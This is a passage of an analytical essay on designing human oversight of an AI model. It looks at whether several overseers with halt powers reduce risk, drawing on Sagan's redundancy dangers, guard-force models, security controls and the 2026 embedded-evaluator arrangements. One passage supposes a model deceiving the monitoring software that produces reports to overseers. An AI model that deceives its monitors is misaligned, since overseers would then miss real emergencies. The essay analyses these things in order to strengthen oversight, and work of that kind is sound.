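**Overcompensation.** People who feel safer may take more risks. Sagan cites research that child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, worried that the cold would prevent a ring from sealing one of the joints. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds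 after a NASA official reminded them of a second ring behind the first. The cold affected both rings, and the shuttle exploded.

Others explain the launch differently. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch on schedule, and Diane Vaughan, in her history of the decision, blamed rules and habits that made NASA accept a risk unless someone could prove it was extreme. The managers' own testimony about the second ring supports Sagan's reading, although all three explanations could be partly true. The case was also a common-mode failure, since the same cold night disabled both the ring and its backup.

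### Bunn's reply

Bunn accepted that guards affect each other, but argued that they can make each other more effective as well as less. Guards at some American plants had said in interviews that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues to have a chance of winning, they might stay and fight. In one of his models, a lone guard is 10% effective, and each added guard makes every member of the force a fifth more effective, up to a total of ten guards. Nine guards are almost certain to succeed, although each is only 43% effective.

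He also thought a traitor matters less in a large force. One traitor among five guards could decide a fight against three attackers, but one among twenty probably could not.

This part of his reply doesn't apply to overseers who can each halt a model alone. Nineteen loyal guards can overpower a disloyal twentieth, but nineteen honest agencies can't prevent a compromised one from halting the model. They could do so only if a halt required several agencies to agree, which would also make them more likely to miss a necessary halt.

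Bunn's other main objection, that a guard force has no single level of effectiveness, does apply here. A force that reliably beats three attackers may lose to ten. Likewise, the 20% chance of missing a halt can't be right for every emergency. An overseer is probably much more likely to notice a model that openly attacks a power company than one that hides its actions.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, rejected the comparison with backup systems as having little relevance to nuclear security. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Apostolakis doubted that additional guards count as backups, since a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Overseers of an AI model fit Sagan's framework better than guards do, because any one of them can carry out or order a halt without the others.

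### A simulation of the three dangers

Ghaffarzadegan built a computer model to test Sagan's ideas and presented a version of it in 2007. It represents a generic security system in which eight guards protect risky facilities that need ten. When security seems too low, managers hire until it reaches the target or the budget runs out. Hiring takes about three months, and people take about six months to notice a change in security. Without side effects, security rises smoothly to the target. Ghaffarzadegan then added Sagan's three dangers, separately and in combination.

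- **Common-mode errors.** Managers can properly supervise ten guards. The chance that a guard is an infiltrator is 0.05% when there are ten guards and 1% when there are twelve. Infiltrators strengthen the terrorists, so the facilities need more guards, and the managers hire again. Security rose at first and then fell before it had reached the target.
- **Social shirking.** Each guard becomes 30% less effective when there are a fifth more guards than the facilities need, and 45% less effective when there are twice as many. On its own, this wasted guards but didn't make security fall. Together with infiltration it made the fall worse, because managers hired even more people to compensate.
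- **Overcompensation.** Managers open more risky facilities when security seems good. On its own, this didn't make security fall either. Over a longer period, with infiltration included, it kept stretching the guards until security failed, even if the terrorists had been weak at the start.

Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the results supported Sagan on common-mode errors and social shirking, but the support is limited because he chose the numbers himself. The collapse comes largely from the twentyfold jump in infiltration between ten guards and twelve. Shirking is fairly harmless on its own because he let each guard's effectiveness level off at 55%, whereas in Sagan's example it falls to zero. The simulation shows that Sagan's dangers can plausibly work together, but not that they do at any real site.

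He recommends that managers expand their ability to supervise guards as fast as they hire them, which seems sound even without the numbers. For an AI developer, that would mean adding staff to check orders and manage accounts before another overseer joins.

### Would a second AI overseer make the first less careful?

Nobody has tested these ideas on organisations that oversee AI models, so they apply only by analogy. Shirking could happen under California's proposal, which gives the developer the first responsibility to act and lets the state step in if the developer refuses. A developer's engineer who sees worrying signs might assume that the state would call if they were serious, while the state's duty officer might assume that the engineer would already have acted.

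The assumptions about guards show how strong this effect would have to be. In the two-sided calculation, a single overseer catches 80% of emergencies. The table applies each assumption to that 80% when a second overseer joins.

| Effect of the second overseer | Each misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% |
| Each becomes 5% less effective (Bunn) | 24% | 6% |
| Each becomes 15% less effective (Bunn) | 32% | 10% |
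| Each loses 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 35% | 12% |
| Each becomes 45% less effective (Ghaffarzadegan) | 56% | 31% |

Two overseers miss fewer emergencies than one in every row except the last, though in some rows much of the second overseer's benefit is lost. In the last row, two overseers do worse than a single overseer because each has become careless enough to miss more than half of emergencies.

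Agencies may also shirk less than the pilots did, because each has its own legal duties and would have to explain to a legislature why it failed to halt a model. A second agency might make the first bolder, just as reinforcements could embolden Bunn's guards. An official who thinks a large company's model must be stopped may hesitate less if another agency has reached the same view.

Overcompensation seems harder to rule out. A developer that knows the state can stop its model might release the model earlier or give it more freedom, just as Thiokol's managers approved the Challenger launch because there was a second O-ring. Emergencies could then become more frequent even if each overseer remained as careful as before.

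### Do both overseers rely on the same information?

The 4% chance that two overseers both miss an emergency is also correct only if they miss emergencies for unrelated reasons. Two agencies that read the same reports from the developer will often make the same mistake. If the developer leaves out a worrying test result, or the model deceives the monitoring software that produces the reports, neither agency sees a reason to act.

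Suppose such a shared blind spot hides 10% of emergencies from everyone, and each overseer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but two overseers both miss 11% of emergencies instead of 4%. Adding more overseers can't bring that figure below 10%. The NASA report *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states the general rule that no amount of redundancy can make total failure less likely than the common cause.

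If an emergency is certain and costs are equal, the total is 22% for one overseer, about 15% for two and 16% for three, so the best number of overseers falls from three to two. Shared weaknesses had the opposite effect in the growth calculations, where they lowered the chance of at least one compromise.

A second overseer therefore helps most when it has its own evidence and different reasons for making mistakes. A developer may be slow to halt a model because it would lose money. An agency doesn't have that reason, but it may understand the model less well and take longer to decide. Pairing a developer with an agency could therefore bring the pair closer to the 4% than pairing two agencies that read the same reports.

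## Limiting what each overseer can do

An agency with its own evidence that a model is dangerous needs some way to act on that evidence, but it may not need a login with all the powers of the developer's engineers. Limiting each overseer to the access it needs, known as least privilege, can lower both its chance of being compromised and the damage a thief could do with that access. Halving either one halves the expected yearly loss that the overseer adds.

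Suppose tighter controls cut each overseer's illustrative 2% yearly chance of being compromised to 0.2%. The chance that at least one of ten overseers is compromised in a year would fall from 18.3% to 2%, and it would take about a hundred overseers to bring it back to 18.3%.

### Fewer powers and shorter outages

The hypothetical regulator's officers had more permissions than they needed because the developer had given them access to its engineers' console. Accounts that could only halt the model would be just as easy to steal, but in the illustrative figures the damage from a stolen account would fall from $500 million to $10 million.

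This limit fails if the program that runs the halt button has more permissions than it needs to halt the model, because an intruder who exploits a flaw in the program gains those permissions. The limit can also weaken as administrators grant extra permissions for one urgent job and never revoke them.

Excess permissions are very common. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, which covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, found that workers used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Many were inactive in a given application, but even active workers left 83% of their permissions unused. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that only 1% of permissions on cloud platforms were used, and that more than half of all identities (people and programs with accounts) had every permission over every resource.

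Both companies sell products that manage permissions, and neither report measured break-ins. Their figures suggest that a regulator's account would probably start with more rights than it needs, but they don't show how many thefts a narrower account would prevent. Microsoft recommends basing permissions on past activity, which would remove an emergency right that nobody has needed yet.

The damage also depends on how long a wrongful halt lasts. A developer that keeps a working copy of the model ready and rehearses the restart might cut the outage from a day to an hour. But an attacker who still has the stolen right to halt the model can do so again, and a restart doesn't undo the harm users suffered during the outage. An easy restart also helps a bribed engineer bring a dangerous model back online.

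### A second proof of identity

The best measurements are of multi-factor authentication, which lowers the chance of a compromise. Meyer, Burt and colleagues studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022 in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023). Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the team used the results to estimate the compromise rate for all accounts. Attackers had compromised about 1.0071% of accounts without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction of 99.22%.

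The team also found 7,861 cases in which an attacker tried a leaked password on an account with multi-factor authentication. The second factor stopped 98.56% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's authenticator app.

Meyer and colleagues all worked at Microsoft, which sells the login service, and their data are now four years old. The study wasn't an experiment, so some of the difference may arise because organisations that require a second proof also take other precautions. The results are also a weaker guide for an overseer, because most attacks on ordinary business accounts probably aren't aimed at anyone in particular. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. The 76% is probably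 the better guide for an agency that foreign intelligence services want to break into.

Suppose half of an agency's 2% yearly risk comes from stolen passwords. If requiring a second proof of identity stops 76% of those attacks, the total falls to 1.24%. Stopping 99% would lower it only to 1.01%, because the risk from forged orders, bribes and software flaws would remain.

### Rights that expire and keys that nobody can copy

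Microsoft recommends granting high-risk permissions only on request, for a limited time and with somebody's approval. An officer's stolen login would then usually be unable to halt the model. If the officer's right to halt the model were active for 88 hours a year, a login stolen at a random moment would work immediately about 1% of the time. But a thief could wait for an active period or request the right himself, so the protection depends heavily on whoever approves requests. If the approval service breaks down during an emergency, the real officer can't act either.

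An expiry date also ends a permission that everyone has forgotten about. It would have removed the signing right that Sky Mavis still held three months after its arrangement with the Axie DAO ended.

Agencies that sign orders can keep the secret key in a dedicated device that never releases it, so an intruder can't steal the key and use it later. An intruder inside the network may still be able to send the device a forged order to sign, so the device should sign only after an official inserts a card or presses a button. At DigiNotar, a key that needed a smartcard probably escaped misuse even though the intruder controlled the server. Agencies that buy the same device would share any flaw in it, and an agency that keeps a spare has to guard that too.

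The case for expiring rights and dedicated devices rests on incidents like these and on expert judgement, rather than on measured reductions.

### Two people for one order

If an order needs a second official's approval, an attacker can't get it issued by deceiving or bribing just one person. Suppose each of the regulator's six duty officers has an independent 0.3% yearly chance of letting an attacker use her right. The regulator's yearly risk is about 1.8% if any officer can act alone and about 0.013% if two must approve.

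This reduction depends on the officers' risks being independent. If a tenth of each officer's risk comes from a shared helpdesk that can reset all their passwords, the total risk triples to about 0.04%, most of it from the helpdesk. The second officer may also approve whatever the first one sends, which is the social shirking that worried Sagan.

Requiring a second officer's approval also makes a missed emergency more likely. Suppose two officers are on call and each independently has a 10% chance of not answering. If either can act alone, the regulator fails to respond 1% of the time. If both must act, it fails 19% of the time. A sensible compromise would let one officer order a short pause and require two for a long halt or any modification.

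### Logs and prompt revocation

Logging mainly reduces the damage from a hidden modification, because a reader can discover the change within hours instead of weeks. Logs fail when nobody reads them, as happened with the unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's service, or when an intruder can edit them, as at DigiNotar. The developer could keep a second copy of the log where neither its engineers nor the agency's officers can change it.

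Revoking access promptly removes logins that are no longer needed. If four former officers still have working logins alongside the six current ones, an attacker has ten people to try instead of six. Microsoft found that over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days. The share was above 80% among accounts belonging to programs and machines, double the figure for 2021. The security company Tenable (2026) found that more than a third of such non-human roles were inactive. Revocation fails when the personnel office doesn't tell the account administrators that somebody has left. A careless administrator might also cancel a serving officer's login just before she needs it.

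Ditz and colleagues recommend intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency, staff training and mock attacks. These measures mostly protect the systems and people involved in oversight rather than limit anyone's permissions. The team derived them from general security research, and nobody yet knows how much most of them would help an AI overseer. The team called for studies of how well common protections work for human oversight.

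### What developers disclose about their own staff

An overseer's power to halt a model is useless against a stolen copy. Delaney and colleagues explain that stealing a model's weights is so serious because the thief can train the safeguards away and the developer no longer controls how the copy is used. They cite *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND.

Regulators have since begun to ask how developers protect their models. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to guard against insiders and to describe their security measures to the AI Office. California and New York require developers to write and follow a plan for managing the risks of internal use, but neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan.

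Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy adds security safeguards when models reach certain levels of capability. A regulator would also need to know whether any employee can copy or change the weights alone. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report headcounts and their rules for each kind of access, including access to retired models that are still highly capable and to versions with fewer safety filters. They also want developers to say which sensitive operations need more than one person's authorisation. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

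### Security terms for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The terms of that access matter for security because an evaluator's stolen login could give an attacker initial access to the company's systems.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers of access for other evaluators, with the lowest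 limited to narrow investigations.

OpenAI announced its arrangements with four evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Depending on the evaluation, evaluators may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

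The companies designed some of these limits to protect trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion in October included having company staff observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The second rule would also prevent a thief who deceived one evaluator from reaching two developers through her.

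Critics object that the limits keep evaluators from learning what they need to know. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

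Von Arx has a good point about oversight, because employees can tell an evaluator what she has overlooked. However, access to Slack creates a security risk. The Twitter attackers used their first stolen logins to learn how the company worked, and years of internal messages would be ideal for that. OpenAI could reduce the risk by letting evaluators search the messages only on a monitored computer in its offices.

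### The hypothetical regulator with a pause order

Suppose the regulator gives up its console logins. An officer who sees an emergency instead signs an order with a key stored in a dedicated device that works only after she inserts her card. The developer's software checks the signature and pauses the model for four hours. The model then restarts unless two officials have signed an extension.

The table changes one thing at a time, using invented probabilities and amounts of damage. It assumes that a four-hour pause does a tenth as much damage as an open-ended wrongful halt.

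| The regulator's right | Yearly chance of a compromise | Damage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login that can halt and modify | 5% | $500 million | $25 million |
| Login that can only halt | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Login that can only pause for four hours | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Signed order that can only pause for four hours | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 |

The signed order adds 1,250 times less expected loss than the unrestricted login. Limiting the damage reduces the loss by a factor of 500, while making the right harder to steal reduces it by only a further factor of 2.5. On these numbers, 25 regulators with signed pause orders would add the same expected loss as one regulator with an open-ended right to halt. However, the 25 regulators would bring about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful pause a year, so users would face more short outages.

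The developer must also prevent a thief from repeating the order. Ten consecutive pauses would stop the model for 40 hours and, on the same figures, cost $10 million. The developer's software could refuse a second pause within a week unless two officials sign. Even a single pause could cost far more than $1 million if the model was defending a company's network and the thief attacked it during the pause.

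Making mistakes less harmful also changes how many overseers are worth having. Suppose someone expects a 0.1% yearly chance of an emergency that would do a hundred times as much harm as a wrongful halt. That person should want only one overseer. If a wrongful pause does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful halt, the emergency is a thousand times as harmful as the mistake, and the same person should want three. This assumes that a pause stops the emergency as reliably as an open-ended halt.

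### Too slow or too dependent?

An official who wants a broader power could dispute this assumption. Cards, devices and approvals can all fail in an emergency. When a pause expires, control may return to the developer that refused to act. The regulator also has to decide whether to pause the model, and the developer holds most of the evidence needed for that decision.

The objection can be correct even when an attacker could do much more harm with a broad right than with a limited one. Suppose the limits raise each overseer's chance of missing an emergency from 20% to 30%, and each year has a 1% chance of an emergency that does a hundred times as much harm as an open-ended wrongful halt. The table gives the expected yearly harm, using one open-ended wrongful halt as the unit. Both columns assume that each overseer has a 2% chance of being compromised.

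| Overseers | Open-ended right to halt | Four-hour pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.033 |

A single overseer does better with the broad right, because missing the emergency matters more than an occasional wrongful halt. With three overseers, the limited right is better, because they rarely all miss the same emergency if their failures are independent, and their mistakes do little harm.

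Good design can also avoid much of the delay. A four-hour limit does not slow the first pause, and the regulator can seek a second approval while the model is stopped. Regular drills would show whether the card and device work at night. The law could let two agency officials, rather than the developer, decide whether to grant an extension, subject to court review. If the developer ignored the order, the agency could send it to the cloud host, though this would give forgers more people to deceive.

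The dependence on the developer's evidence is harder to remove, and there were several examples of it in 2026. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that they got less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

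Even with its broader access, METR could not publish everything it learned. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them, but a regulator with only the published report could not check those conclusions itself.

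None of these evaluators could halt a model, and being able to would not by itself have given them the missing evidence. A regulator can have wide access to information and a very narrow right to act. For example, it could read unredacted test results but order only a four-hour pause. The law would need to require this access, since a developer that grants it voluntarily can also withdraw it. Wide access would give a thief who broke into the regulator more to read, but he still couldn't use it to change the model.
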